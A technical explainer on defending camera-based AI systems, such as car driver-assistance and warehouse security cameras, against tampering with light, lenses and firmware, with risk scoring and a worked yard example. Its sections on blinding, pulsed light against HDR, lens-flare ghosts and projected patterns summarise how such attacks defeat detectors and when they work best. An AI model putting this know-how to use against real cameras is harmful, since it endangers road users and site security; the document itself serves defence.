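# Protecting camera-based AI from tampering with light, lenses and firmware

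## How a camera turns light into data for an AI model

A camera-based AI system passes images from one or more cameras to a trained model, a program that has learned from many examples to find objects, read signs or recognise people. Driver-assistance systems, delivery robots, factory inspection lines and security cameras all work this way. Light passes through a protective cover, a lens and filters to a sensor, which converts it into electrical signals. Software then builds an image from the signals, and the model receives only an array of numbers representing that image. Anyone who can interfere with one of these steps can change the model's input without altering the model or its files.

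Two cameras serve as running examples. One sits behind the windscreen of a car and feeds software that detects lanes, signs, pedestrians and other vehicles. The other hangs above the gate of a warehouse yard and feeds software that raises an alert when a person enters at night. The car's camera has to handle tunnels, low sun and oncoming headlamps within a single trip. The yard camera has the same view for years, and a stranger can stand below it until someone objects.

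Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of research on the security and robustness of vehicle cameras, divide the path from scene to model into four layers:

- the physical world, meaning objects and the light that they emit or reflect
- the sensor layer, with the lens, the colour filters, the sensor chip and its readout
- the data preparation layer, where an image signal processor (ISP) turns raw sensor readings into a finished image
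- the application layer, which holds the AI model and any other software that uses the image

The layers are conceptual, and one chip may host parts of two. Data flows down the list, but control signals flow back up. Software near the bottom of the list sets the sensor's exposure and configures the ISP, so a disturbance in one frame can change how the camera captures the next.

### From the scene to the sensor

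A pixel's value rises with the number of photons that reach it, whether they come from a pedestrian's coat or from a torch. At night, headlamps and street lamps can be up to five orders of magnitude brighter than the dark regions beside them, according to *ISETHDR*, a simulation of driving scenes (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024). In those dark regions, a small pixel collects only a few dozen photons during a 16-millisecond exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count for a pixel that receives 36 photons on average will typically be off by about six, and a dim pedestrian may differ from the background by less than that. Anyone with a line of sight to the camera can add to the light that reaches its pixels.

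The light then passes through the cover (the windscreen for the car, a dome or flat window for the yard camera) and enters the lens, which should focus all rays from one point of the scene onto one point on the sensor. The lens discards whatever lies outside its field of view and blurs whatever is out of focus. It also misdirects a little of the light. *Glare Aware Photography* (Raskar, Agrawal and colleagues, 2008) states that an uncoated glass surface reflects 4% to 8% of the light that meets it, and that a lens with *n* surfaces can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ghost images, or 45 for a lens of five separate elements. Modern coatings reduce the reflections, so any pair of surfaces typically misdirects less than one ten-thousandth of a lamp's intensity, according to Liu and colleagues. But if the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as the road, a ghost with one ten-thousandth of the lamp's intensity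 is still ten times as bright as the road.

Dust and scratches also scatter light. *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) attributes haze and bright radial streaks to them. These streaks, hazes and false spots are all called lens flare. An outsider can reach the outer surface of the cover more easily than any other part of the optics, and can dirty it, scratch it or put a sticker on it.

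The infrared-cut filter sits behind or within the lens. Silicon sensors record near-infrared light, which people cannot see, and the filter blocks it so that colours look natural. Many security cameras move the filter aside at night to use infrared lamps, which creates a weakness discussed in a later section.

The sensor's light-sensitive elements cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers cover them with a colour filter array, a mosaic that lets one colour through to each pixel. The common Bayer pattern repeats a block of two green pixels, one red and one blue. Each pixel measures one colour and the ISP later estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the colour values in a finished image are estimates. Car makers often prefer arrays with clear pixels (RCCB or RCCC, where C means clear), which admit more light but capture less colour information. Kühr and colleagues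 found no published attack or defence that dealt with the colour filter array.

The sensor discards most of the information in the light. Each pixel adds up the energy that arrives from all directions, over its whole area, during the whole exposure and across every wavelength that passes the filters, as *Differentiable Sensor Layouts for End-to-End Learning of Task-Specific Camera Parameters* (2023) sets out in its measurement equation. The result is a single number that doesn't record which direction a photon came from or when during the exposure it arrived. A pixel that receives more light than it can record is saturated, and any detail above that limit is lost.

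Most CMOS sensors, the usual kind in phones, cars and security cameras, have a rolling shutter, which exposes and reads the image row by row. The delay between neighbouring rows is on the order of microseconds, according to *RnGCam* (2025). With 1,080 rows and a delay of 10 microseconds, the last row starts about 11 milliseconds after the first, and in that time a car at motorway speed travels about 30 centimetres. A short pulse of light reaches only the rows that are exposing at that moment, so it appears as a horizontal stripe. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the stripe's strength depends on how much of the row's exposure the pulse overlaps. Ordinary screens cause similar bands unintentionally, so a defender who treats every band as an attack will have many false alarms. *VDFP* (2026) notes that shorter exposures make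 the bands from screens worse.

### Auto-exposure

Auto-exposure is the control loop that sets a camera's exposure time and gain to keep image brightness near a target. Gain is amplification of the sensor signal, and it brightens the image and its noise alike. For a pixel below saturation,

recorded level = *k* × luminance × exposure time × gain ÷ (f-number)²

where luminance is the brightness of the scene, the f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the diameter of its opening, and *k* is a constant of the camera. Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, use the same relation for a single pixel, with the optics already counted in the number of photons that arrive. Many car and security cameras have a fixed opening, which leaves the loop with time and gain.

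Suppose the car's camera has an f-number of 2, a *k* of 0.24 and a target level of 120 on a linear scale from 0 to 255. The car drives through a dark underpass:

| Moment | Luminance (cd/m²) | Exposure time | Gain | Recorded level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | 400 | 5 ms | 1 | 120 |
| First frame in the underpass | 50 | 5 ms | 1 | 15 |
| After the loop has adjusted | 50 | 20 ms | 2 | 120 |
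| First frame back in daylight | 400 | 20 ms | 2 | 960, cut off at 255 |

In the third row, a longer exposure blurs anything that moves, and higher gain increases noise. In Yan and colleagues' noise model, doubling the gain at the same recorded level doubles the noise variance from photons and quadruples the variance from heat in the sensor. In the fourth row, the frame is white until the loop adjusts.

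Real tunnels are harsher. Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, cite light changes of more than 120 decibels (a million to one) within a second as a car leaves a tunnel, while a 12-bit camera spans at most 72 decibels (about 4,000 to one). They also compared eight auto-exposure methods for robot navigation on 13.4 kilometres of recorded routes, and the classical method performed best, so more elaborate control is apparently not an easy fix. *Pixel-wise Exposure for Highly Robust In-Vehicle Remote-PPG* (2026) notes that conventional methods are also limited to one setting for the whole camera at each instant, and that some lag behind abrupt changes.

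Because that single setting applies to the whole frame, a light in one part of the scene changes the brightness everywhere. Suppose someone shines a lamp at the yard camera, and the lamp and its glare saturate 30% of the frame. If the loop holds the average at 120 and the glare stays at 255, the other 70% has to fall to about 62, roughly half its former level. A person at the unlit end of the yard looks darker in the image, even though the light there hasn't changed. The loop's exposure time and gain reflect the event, so they are useful evidence if the camera logs them.

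### High-dynamic-range capture

No single exposure suits a scene with both headlamps and unlit cyclists. Liu and colleagues photographed such a scene with a phone at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds. The cyclist became easier to see as the exposure grew, but at the longest setting, flare from the headlamps behind spread far enough to hide much of the rider.

High-dynamic-range (HDR) capture gets around this by recording the scene at several sensitivities and merging the results. Temporal HDR takes a short exposure for the bright areas and a longer one for the dark areas, in quick succession. Single-shot HDR makes both recordings at once. In the split-pixel sensor that Liu and colleagues simulated, every pixel contains a large light detector and a small one that is a hundredth as sensitive, so the small detector still registers detail where the large one has saturated.

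The type of HDR makes a considerable difference to security. Kühr and colleagues showed on their test bench that HDR can reduce the effect of a blinding attack with strong light. But temporal HDR works only if the light stays steady between exposures, and in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption with pulsed light. The pulses triggered the low-visibility response of a battery-powered Wyze security camera in all ten trials, while steady or randomly timed light never did. The added light could even make the merged image darker than it was without the lamp. The attack does not target single-shot HDR, so a buyer who reads "HDR" on a data sheet should ask which kind it is.

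### The ISP, the data link and the model

The sensor outputs a raw image, which contains one number per pixel, often 12 bits deep and roughly proportional to the light received. Even a raw image may already be processed, since many sensors correct defective pixels or compress the brightness range on the chip.

The ISP turns this into a processed image. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) gives the usual order of steps: the ISP subtracts the signal that the sensor produces in darkness, fills in the missing colours (demosaicing), reduces noise, balances the colours so that neutral surfaces look neutral, applies a 3×3 colour-correction matrix and compresses the brightness range (tone mapping). *FreqAdapt* (2026) adds sharpening, which amplifies fine detail to make up for blur from the lens and demosaicing. Each pixel then has three colour values, commonly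 of 8 bits each, which are no longer proportional to the amount of light. Noise reduction may also have removed faint details of the scene, and sharpening may have strengthened details that were not in it.

Raw data preserves more evidence for an investigator, but it is not necessarily better for a model. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) reports that most raw values fall at the low or high end of the range, which can make training unstable.

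An attack can succeed or fail depending on how the camera's image signal processor (ISP) processes the image. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, placed the same image classifier behind different ISPs and computed small disturbances that would fool it behind only one of them. They reached a 92% success rate against a chosen automotive ISP, and about 90% with a variant aimed at a particular lens. Testing the model alone on clean image files provides little evidence about its exposure to such attacks. Replacing an ISP or updating its settings changes the system under test, even if the model stays the same. Most ISPs are also proprietary, so the operator cannot inspect the processing controlled by the firmware, the software stored in the camera.

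The data link should only carry data, although compression along the way may discard detail. In a typical car, the sensor sends nearly raw data over a coaxial cable to a computer that contains the ISP. The yard camera has its ISP inside the housing and sends compressed video over the building's network. Kühr and colleagues rated the one attack they found on a sensor's cable as low risk because it needs purpose-built equipment and several experts. But that rating concerns vehicles, and an intruder can reach a network link from far more places.

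Finally, software shrinks or crops the image to the size the model accepts. This step also discards pixels, and attackers have made large images whose hidden content becomes visible only after shrinking. The model then returns its labels, boxes or alerts.

### Where tampering with image formation fits

Phan and colleagues distinguish two familiar ways to fool an image classifier. An attacker can edit the digital image after capture or place a printed pattern or other object in the scene. Between these two stages, an attacker can also tamper with the image as the camera forms it, by changing the incoming light, the optics, the sensor's timing or the processing.

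Different checks catch tampering at different points between the scene and the saved file. A digital signature applied when the frame leaves the camera can expose a later edit to the file but not glare, because the camera also signs frames that contain glare. A guard walking past a stop sign can notice a sticker on it, but checking the sign won't reveal a smear on a car's windscreen. Some attacks depend on both the scene and the camera. For example, rapidly modulated light on a traffic sign can look steady to a passer-by while a camera's rolling shutter records it as stripes.

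### Why pixels alone cannot locate a streak

Suppose one pixel in the car's image has a level of 140. The road may have supplied all of it, or the road may have supplied 100 and stray light from an oncoming headlamp the other 40. The sensor records only the total, so the pixel's level does not show how much came from each source. The same is true of every pixel in a streak of light. A wet road that reflects a lamp and a scratched windscreen that scatters its light can produce the same array of numbers, and a model that receives the same array cannot distinguish the two cases.

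Lens flare often has typical shapes, and researchers have trained networks to remove it. These networks estimate the flare-free image by relying on what flare usually looks like, so they may fail when an attacker produces an unusual kind.

Telling the two apart reliably requires information that an ordinary sensor discards or never captures. Raskar and colleagues recovered some of it by placing a fine mask in front of the sensor, so that it recorded rays from different directions separately. Light from a point in sharp focus reaches its pixel evenly from across the lens, while an internal reflection arrives from only one direction and stands out. The mask blocked some light and reduced the resolution somewhat, and the method could not remove the broad haze of a dusty lens. A sequence of frames can also help the car, because a mark on the windscreen stays in the same place in the image while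 the road moves past. This does not help the yard camera, because its view is fixed.

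## Deciding which attacks to defend against

Defending a camera against every kind of interference would cost too much, so protection starts with a threat assessment. The defender lists who might attack, what they can reach and what they want, then rates each combination to decide which to deal with first.

### Who can reach the camera, and what they want

An attacker's access determines which parts of the camera they can change and how long the change lasts.

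| Access | What the attacker can change | How long the change usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Light from a distance | The light that enters the lens | Until the attacker leaves |
| A brief touch | The outer surface of the lens or cover | Until someone cleans or replaces it |
| Maintenance or supply chain | The lens, infrared-cut filter, sensor or firmware | Possibly the camera's whole life |
| Network | The settings, firmware or video stream, often on many cameras at once | Until someone finds the change |

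Far more people can shine a lamp at the camera or touch its cover than can open the housing or log in, but people with the second kind of access can do more. For example, someone who controls the firmware can replace the entire picture.

Attackers also differ in their aims. They may want to:

- blind the camera, so that it detects nothing useful
- hide an object, such as a person at the gate
- create an object that isn't there
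- change an object's class, for example from a stop sign to a speed limit sign
- bias a measurement, such as the distance to the car ahead

*SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) uses similar categories in a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) also separates untargeted attacks, where any error will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular error. Blinding usually takes the least skill because any loss of detail helps the attacker. Making a warehouse camera detect objects that aren't there can also do harm, because a guard who gets ten false alerts a night may stop checking them.

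It helps to write each threat as a sentence that states the attacker's access, their aim and the consequence, such as "someone on the street dazzles the yard camera so that an accomplice can enter without an alert".

### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates a risk

ISO/SAE 21434 is a 2021 cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Under it, an assessor rates how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do, then combines the two into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5. Kühr and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and Clemson University, applied this method to published camera attacks. They rated feasibility by adding up points for four kinds of difficulty:

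| What the attacker needs | Points |
|---|---|
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | none 0, partial 5, full 11 |
| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, purpose-built 7, several purpose-built items 9 |

A higher total means a more difficult attack. Totals of 0–13 give high feasibility (4), 14–19 medium (3), 20–24 low (2) and 25 or more very low (1). The reviewers left out the standard's fifth parameter, the time an attack takes to develop, because most of these attacks exploit fixed properties of the hardware.

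Impact runs from negligible (1) through moderate (2) and major (3) to severe (4). The standard recommends considering safety, financial, operational and privacy damage. Kühr and colleagues used safety and operation, and added a criterion of their own that gives targeted attacks a higher impact than untargeted ones. Their risk matrix follows from

risk = 5 × impact × feasibility ÷ 16

rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up and a minimum of 1. Suppose an attack on the car's camera takes an expert (6), partial knowledge (5), easy access (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 16, so feasibility is medium. If the attack could kill someone, the impact is severe and the risk is 5 × 4 × 3 ÷ 16 = 3.75, which rounds to 4.

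The standard leaves the choice of formula or matrix to the assessor, so two companies' ratings are comparable only if both combined the inputs the same way.

The reviewers also replaced "opportunity" with the distance at which the original researchers had tested the attack. An attack from up to 100 metres scored 0, while one that worked only within 10 centimetres scored 10. This makes sense for a moving car, but it overstates the difficulty of touching a parked one. Remote attacks also scored 10, which may be too high for a yard camera on a poorly protected network.

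### Which attacks the review rated highest

Kühr and colleagues reviewed 77 papers, of which 42 concern security and 35 concern robustness, meaning how well a camera copes with natural disturbances such as weather and noise. They sorted the attacks into eight classes:

- changing patterns that a projector or screen adds to the scene
- fixed patterns, such as printed images and stickers on objects
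- targeted light, such as a laser or a strong lamp
- sound or electromagnetic interference that distorts the image
- attacks on image processing, such as scaling
- light timed to exploit the rolling shutter
- digital changes to the image
- attacks that delay the processing

Thirteen attacks received a high risk rating (4 or 5). Eleven of them take effect in the scene or at the sensor. All four attacks rated 5 use light. Two project images onto objects, one points a laser at traffic lights, and one shines infrared light at the camera. None of the four requires knowledge of the target's internal workings. Four of the six high-rated attacks at the sensor exploit the rolling shutter.

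Five other sensor attacks got low ratings, partly because they worked only from less than a metre away. Attacks through the car's own software can do great damage, but many are less feasible because the attacker must first break into another component.

Gaps in the research also limit how far readers can rely on these ratings. Only five of the 42 security papers deal mainly with the data preparation layer, which contains the ISP, even though every image passes through it. The reviewers found no paper devoted solely to defence at the sensor, and no defence that acts in the scene. They also consider checking camera images against digital signals from roadside equipment an underexplored idea.

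None of the eight classes covers dirt on the lens or replaced firmware. A defender who copied the review's ranking would therefore leave out two of the four kinds of access in the first table, and probably the cheapest attack.

### How often a fooled model changes what the vehicle does

Most experiments measure only the model's output. But a car tracks objects over many frames, may check them against other sensors, and brakes only when a hazard is close. In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers to see whether errors would persist through these steps. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out where the vehicle is), researchers had tested only four on systems that combine several sensors. In Khan and colleagues' review, only 15 of the 48 studies included real-world tests. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level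 Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) selected 21 of 1,125 candidate papers as closely relevant to failures of the whole vehicle. Most studies never measured whether attacks that succeed in the laboratory also succeed in driving, so there is no reliable overall rate for how often they do.

Studies that measured both found a large gap between how often an attack fools a detector and how often it changes what the car does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs with published attack patterns on them and fed the detection rates into a driving simulator. The strongest pattern defeated its detector 71.2% of the time, yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour. The patterns failed at distances where the car still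 had room to stop. At 30 miles per hour it needed about 15 metres, and one detector still recognised its altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres.

But when the same researchers redesigned the patterns to account for the car's braking distance and tracking, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The first result was therefore due partly to a weakness in the original attacks, as well as to a strength in the car.

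Tests on production cars support the same conclusion. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put printed stickers on signs and drove four recent car models past them. Out of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed on every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The other two combinations succeeded on all three runs, both against the stop-sign recognition of one car, so a low average doesn't show that every car is safe. One of these two attacks used a method that had transferred to other models only 18.9% of the time in its original tests.

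Three of the four cars also kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, until they had driven past its position. This makes hiding a sign harder and creating one easier. Suppose an attack fools the detector with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments. Hiding a sign requires success every time, which has probability *pⁿ*, while creating one requires only a single success, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, the probability is 3% for hiding a sign and 97% for creating one.

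The yard camera's alert rule has the same trade-off. If one detection triggers an alert, an intruder has to stay hidden in every frame, but a single false detection will wake the guard. Requiring ten detections in a row reduces false alerts, but then the intruder only has to go undetected in one of every ten frames.

### Are these attacks overrated or underrated?

Sceptics doubt these attacks are practical because an attacker has to meet many conditions at once. Zhang and colleagues point out that lasers, strong light and infrared light are difficult to aim accurately. These attacks also weaken at close range, where an object fills more pixels, and close objects are the ones that make a car brake. Many attacks have to persist over consecutive frames, and some cause harm only in particular traffic situations. The models they target are also often old. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested patterns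 made for YOLO v2, v3 and v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are object detectors from between 2015 and 2020. A pattern computed for one model may have no effect on another.

These objections apply much more strongly to attacks meant to make a moving car commit one particular mistake than to attacks meant only to degrade a fixed camera's image. A stationary target is easier to aim at, and a newer model cannot recover detail that saturation has destroyed. The yard camera may also have no second sensor or map to correct it, in which case a missed detection is a failure of the whole system.

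Some attacks also need no operator, so an attacker may not have to aim or time anything during the attack. In a case study in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed pattern looked different from each angle as the car approached. The target's estimated position shifted by 0.31, 0.63 and 0.91 metres in three successive frames, so the target appeared to move into the car's path, and the driving software braked hard. The evaluation used public datasets and a limited set of models, so it does not show that production cars would react this way.

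Deniability is harder to measure. A greasy smear could come from a vandal or a careless cleaner, and low sun can look much like an attacker's lamp. Zhang and colleagues' lowest grade of attack intensity covers errors that are invisible or indistinguishable from ordinary faults. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually, though gradual attacks would attract the least attention. A defender has to deal with smears and glare whatever their cause, so the same money protects against both accidents and attacks.

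These reviews don't show how often people carry out such attacks. They collect research papers rather than police or insurance records, and their success rates come from experiments. Khan and colleagues cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road-safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, but they don't say whether any involved deliberate interference. A risk value is therefore not a forecast of how often attacks will happen. For the yard, the site's own records of vandalism, break-ins and unexplained camera faults are a better guide.

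### A worked example: the yard camera

The standard was written for vehicles, but its arithmetic works for a building if the assessor redefines the impact levels. For this yard, an impact is severe if the alert fails and nobody notices, and major if the alert fails but the recording later shows that something was wrong. It is moderate if a guard learns of the failure within minutes and can respond. The scores below are illustrative and base opportunity on actual access to the site instead of distance.

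| Attack | Expertise + knowledge + opportunity + equipment | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smear or sticker on the dome | 0 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Bright lamp from the street | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | High | Major | 4 |
| Altered firmware, installed over the network | 6 + 5 + 4 + 0 = 15 | Medium | Severe | 4 |
| Projected pattern that makes the detector miss a person | 6 + 11 + 1 + 4 = 22 | Low | Severe | 3 |

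Suppose the site has €5,000 to spend. A monitor that warns the guard when the picture becomes blurred or saturated costs €2,000. It reduces the impact of both the smear and the lamp to moderate, and the risk of each to 3. Moving the cameras to a separate, locked-down network costs €2,500. This changes the opportunity rating to difficult (10 instead of 4), which raises the firmware attack's total to 21 and lowers its risk to 3. The monitor would not reduce the firmware risk, because altered firmware can send it a clean picture.

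Retraining the detector to resist projected patterns would cost the whole €5,000 and leave the three higher risks unchanged. The two cheaper measures together cost €4,500 and reduce every risk on the list to 3.

The ranking depends on the inputs, so the assessor should change them one at a time and see how it changes. The projected pattern ranks last mainly because it requires full knowledge of the detector, which adds 11 points. If the supplier installed a model that anyone can download, those points no longer apply, so the total falls to 11 and the risk rises from 3 to 5. The site should ask the supplier which model it uses before spending anything.

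## Attacks with visible light

An attacker using visible light needs only a line of sight to the camera or to something in its view. The light can saturate the sensor, cause auto-exposure errors, form false images inside the lens, change how an object looks, or make a rolling-shutter camera record stripes.

Distance and daylight limit nearly all of these attacks. Light from an ordinary lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a lamp delivers a quarter as much light from 10 metres as from 5. A laser beam spreads much less, which is one reason researchers often use lasers. Added light also makes less difference when the scene is already bright. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) measured 40,000 lux at a road junction at noon, 4,000 at dusk and 30 at night, where lux is the unit for light falling on a surface. A lamp that adds 400 lux raises the total by 1% at noon but makes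 it about 14 times as high at night.

### Saturating the sensor

A strong light aimed at the lens saturates the pixels it reaches, and scattering in the optics spreads the light to nearby pixels. Auto-exposure can compensate only down to its shortest exposure and lowest gain. Researchers call the result blinding, which may affect all or part of the frame.

Early experiments worked only at short range. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a survey, gives a range of 50 to 200 centimetres for one such attack. Attacks can also damage a camera permanently. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes a camera that never recovered after a brief burst from a red laser blinded it almost completely. If a bright patch stays in the image after the light has gone, the sensor may need replacing.

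Kühr and colleagues tested how well HDR capture resists blinding by placing a stop sign 10 metres from a small camera module and pointing a laser at the camera from just below the sign. They then ran an object detector from the R-CNN family on the images. Detectors give each object a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the software ignores objects that score below a chosen threshold.

| Object | No laser | Laser, HDR off | Laser, HDR on |
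|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign above the laser | 0.9996 | not detected | 0.9895 |
| Reference stop sign | 0.9997 | 0.9997 | 0.9995 |
| Building labelled as a train | not detected | 0.9923 | 0.9672 |

HDR recovered the real sign but did not remove the false train. It shrank the saturated area considerably in the green and blue channels and less in the red, where the laser was strongest. Turning HDR on also reduced the camera's resolution from 4608 × 2592 to 2304 × 1296 pixels, so a distant pedestrian would cover a quarter as many pixels. The test used one scene and a stationary camera, so it shows that HDR can help but not how often.

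A second camera with an overlapping view is another countermeasure, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* lists it first. It works only if one light cannot reach both lenses. In the yard, that means mounting the second camera on a different wall from the first.

Blinding is at least easy to notice. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) write in *They See Me Rollin'* that a simple brightness threshold or a check of the exposure settings can reveal it (a later section explains how to set such alarms). They add that in bright surroundings the effect weakens quickly with distance from the light in the image, so much of the frame stays usable. The unaffected reference sign in the table is consistent with this.

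### Misleading auto-exposure and HDR

A light too weak to blind the camera can still hide things, because auto-exposure darkens the whole frame in response. Man and colleagues measured this with a sheet of white paper and a projector aimed at the camera. Their results fit a simple relation:

remaining brightness = ambient light ÷ (ambient light + added light)

Suppose the light in the yard at night measures 30 lux at the camera. A lamp that adds another 30 lux there halves the recorded brightness of everything else, and one that adds 270 lux reduces it to a tenth. At dusk, when the light measures 4,000 lux, adding 270 lux would still leave 94% of the recorded brightness.

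Bursts of light exploit the delay in the camera's control loop, which also affects cars entering or leaving a tunnel. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, cameras typically took one to six seconds to stabilise, during which the vehicle could not detect objects. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 83 metres in six seconds. Newer cameras may recover faster, so buyers should measure the recovery time instead of relying on the old figure.

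Many security cameras let the operator choose which part of the frame sets the exposure. If the yard camera measures only the area around the gate, a lamp elsewhere in the view affects the exposure less, but glare that spreads across the gate still affects it.

Pulsed light can also disrupt temporal HDR, because a pulse may add much more light to the long exposure than to the short one. Domeke and colleagues measured the effect on seven cameras indoors, in low light and at two metres. Under pulsed light, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 34% of those from the Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker than under steady light of the same measured strength.

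These percentages overstate the darkening because they compare against frames brightened by the steady light. On the Wyze camera, the median brightness level was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under pulsed light. The pulsed light left the picture only a little darker than the unlit scene, which was already almost black. Images from other cameras mostly became brighter or lost contrast in places. One camera without HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, so HDR merging cannot explain every effect.

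The seven cameras in Domeke and colleagues' study included the same type of module that Kühr and colleagues had used in their laser test. About 20% of that module's frames were less than half as bright under the timed pulses as under randomly timed flashes.

The researchers also tested a parked car fitted with a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source driving software OpenPilot. The display normally showed a red, blocked path when an object was ahead, but it showed no path when the light pulsed three metres in front of the camera. The contrast between a traffic cone and its background fell by as much as 90.8%, and the cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter instead. The car never moved and the researchers could not see the software's internal state, so the test does not show whether a moving car would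 have braked.

This attack is almost completely ineffective in daylight. In simulation, it changed brightness by less than about 8% in daytime, even at the closest distance, and at night its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres.

As a defence, Domeke and colleagues compared the brightness of each exposure with its normal level and discarded any that stood out before merging the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, this caught every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The median error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. But the simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and a harmless change in lighting could also make the camera discard a good one. The prototype took 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for video at 30 frames per second, where each frame allows 33. Usually only the camera's manufacturer can add this check, because it must run before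 the camera merges the exposures.

### Forming false images through lens flare

GhostImage describes an attack that uses a projector to create ghosts, which are caused by reflections inside the camera's lens. A ghost appears away from its light source, so the projector can stand to one side while its ghost overlaps a stop sign in the image. Without the ghost, the projector would have to stand in front of the sign. A projector sends out many beams of different colours, and several can contribute to the same ghost, forming a small picture instead of a uniform blob. Auto-exposure strengthens the attack because it dims the real scene more than the ghost.

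Man and colleagues found that the light source, the centre of the image and the ghost lie on a straight line. The ratio of their distances stays constant for each ghost as the source moves. An investigator can use this to work out where the light behind a suspicious shape came from, even if the source is outside the frame.

In the main experiment, a camera designed for automated driving supplied images to a classifier that distinguished eight kinds of traffic sign with 96% accuracy. The researchers tried to create a chosen sign on a blackboard, or to turn a printed sign into another chosen one. With an attacker who knew the camera but not the classifier, the success rates in the laboratory were:

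| Distance | Creating a sign | Changing a sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 41% | 33% |
| 2 m | 36% | 33% |
| 3 m | 34% | 34% |
| 4 m | 15% | 10% |
| 5 m | 10% | 0% |

The rates fall because the ghost contains less detail at longer distances. It is 32 × 32 projector pixels at one metre and 2 × 2 at five. The last two rates for creating a sign are close to chance, since a classifier that always gave the same answer would match one target in eight, or 12.5%.

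An attacker who also knows the classifier can compute patterns that fool it even at low resolution, and the success rate reached 100% at short range. The researchers tested this stronger attack outdoors, with the camera on a car's bonnet and the projector on the kerb about four metres away. None of the attempts to make the classifier mistake one sign for another succeeded at noon, but 51% succeeded at dusk and 42.9% at night. Every attempt to make it read a stop sign as a yield sign worked at dusk and at night.

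These rates apply to a classifier given only the part of the image containing the ghost. A complete system must first find that region, and the researchers assumed that it would. They did show that YOLOv3, an object detector, found one projected stop sign by itself.

They also report 100% success against a Ring indoor security camera at one metre, but this is little evidence of how the attack would work in a yard. The researchers pointed the camera at six pictures on a monitor, and the classifier had no category for people. They used sunglasses, sweatshirts and similar items instead, and counted any wrong answer as a success. It remains untested whether such a ghost would stop a person detector from raising an alert.

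The attack also fails unless the ghost covers almost all of the object, so a moving camera is much harder to attack than a fixed one. Success depends on the lens too. When the attack was used without retuning on a second camera with a simpler lens, its success rate in creating signs fell from 75% at one metre to 12.5% at four.

A lens hood blocks light from outside the field of view, but it can narrow the view and doesn't block a source within it. Man and colleagues were also working on software to recognise malicious ghosts. They expected false alarms because natural flare is common and varied. An attacker could also design ghosts to evade the detector. Scratches on the lens cover can turn ordinary lamps into streaks (covered in the later section on lens damage). Light aimed at one camera of a stereo pair can distort the pair's distance estimates (discussed in the section on other sensors).

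### Projecting patterns and casting shadows

An attacker can change the light on an object instead of aiming at the camera. The camera records the object's reflectance multiplied by all the light that falls on it, including any projected pattern. A projector can only add light, so it cannot darken a white surface, and it has little effect on black surfaces because they reflect little light. In full sun, a pattern that adds 400 lux to a white sign brightens it by 1%, which the camera's noise may hide. At dusk the change is 10%, and at night the pattern can supply most of the light on the sign.

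A shadow attack blocks direct sunlight and leaves only light from the sky, so it needs the bright conditions in which a projector fails. Trees and lamp posts cast shadows on signs every day, which makes a deliberate one hard to recognise.

Most published attacks of this kind date from 2021 and 2022. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lists OPAD (2021), which projects patterns onto objects; AdvLB (2021), which uses a laser beam; and Adversarial Shadow (2022). All three target classifiers, which receive a picture of one object and do not have to find it in a scene. SLAP, a projection attack from 2021, targets sign detection, which is closer to what a car has to do.

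The cameras in these experiments can also differ from those in cars. Kühr and colleagues note that OPAD used a consumer Canon camera with a sensor area of 332 square millimetres, about ten times that of the phone camera in another study. A larger sensor usually collects more light and produces less noise, so a smaller one may not record the same faint pattern.

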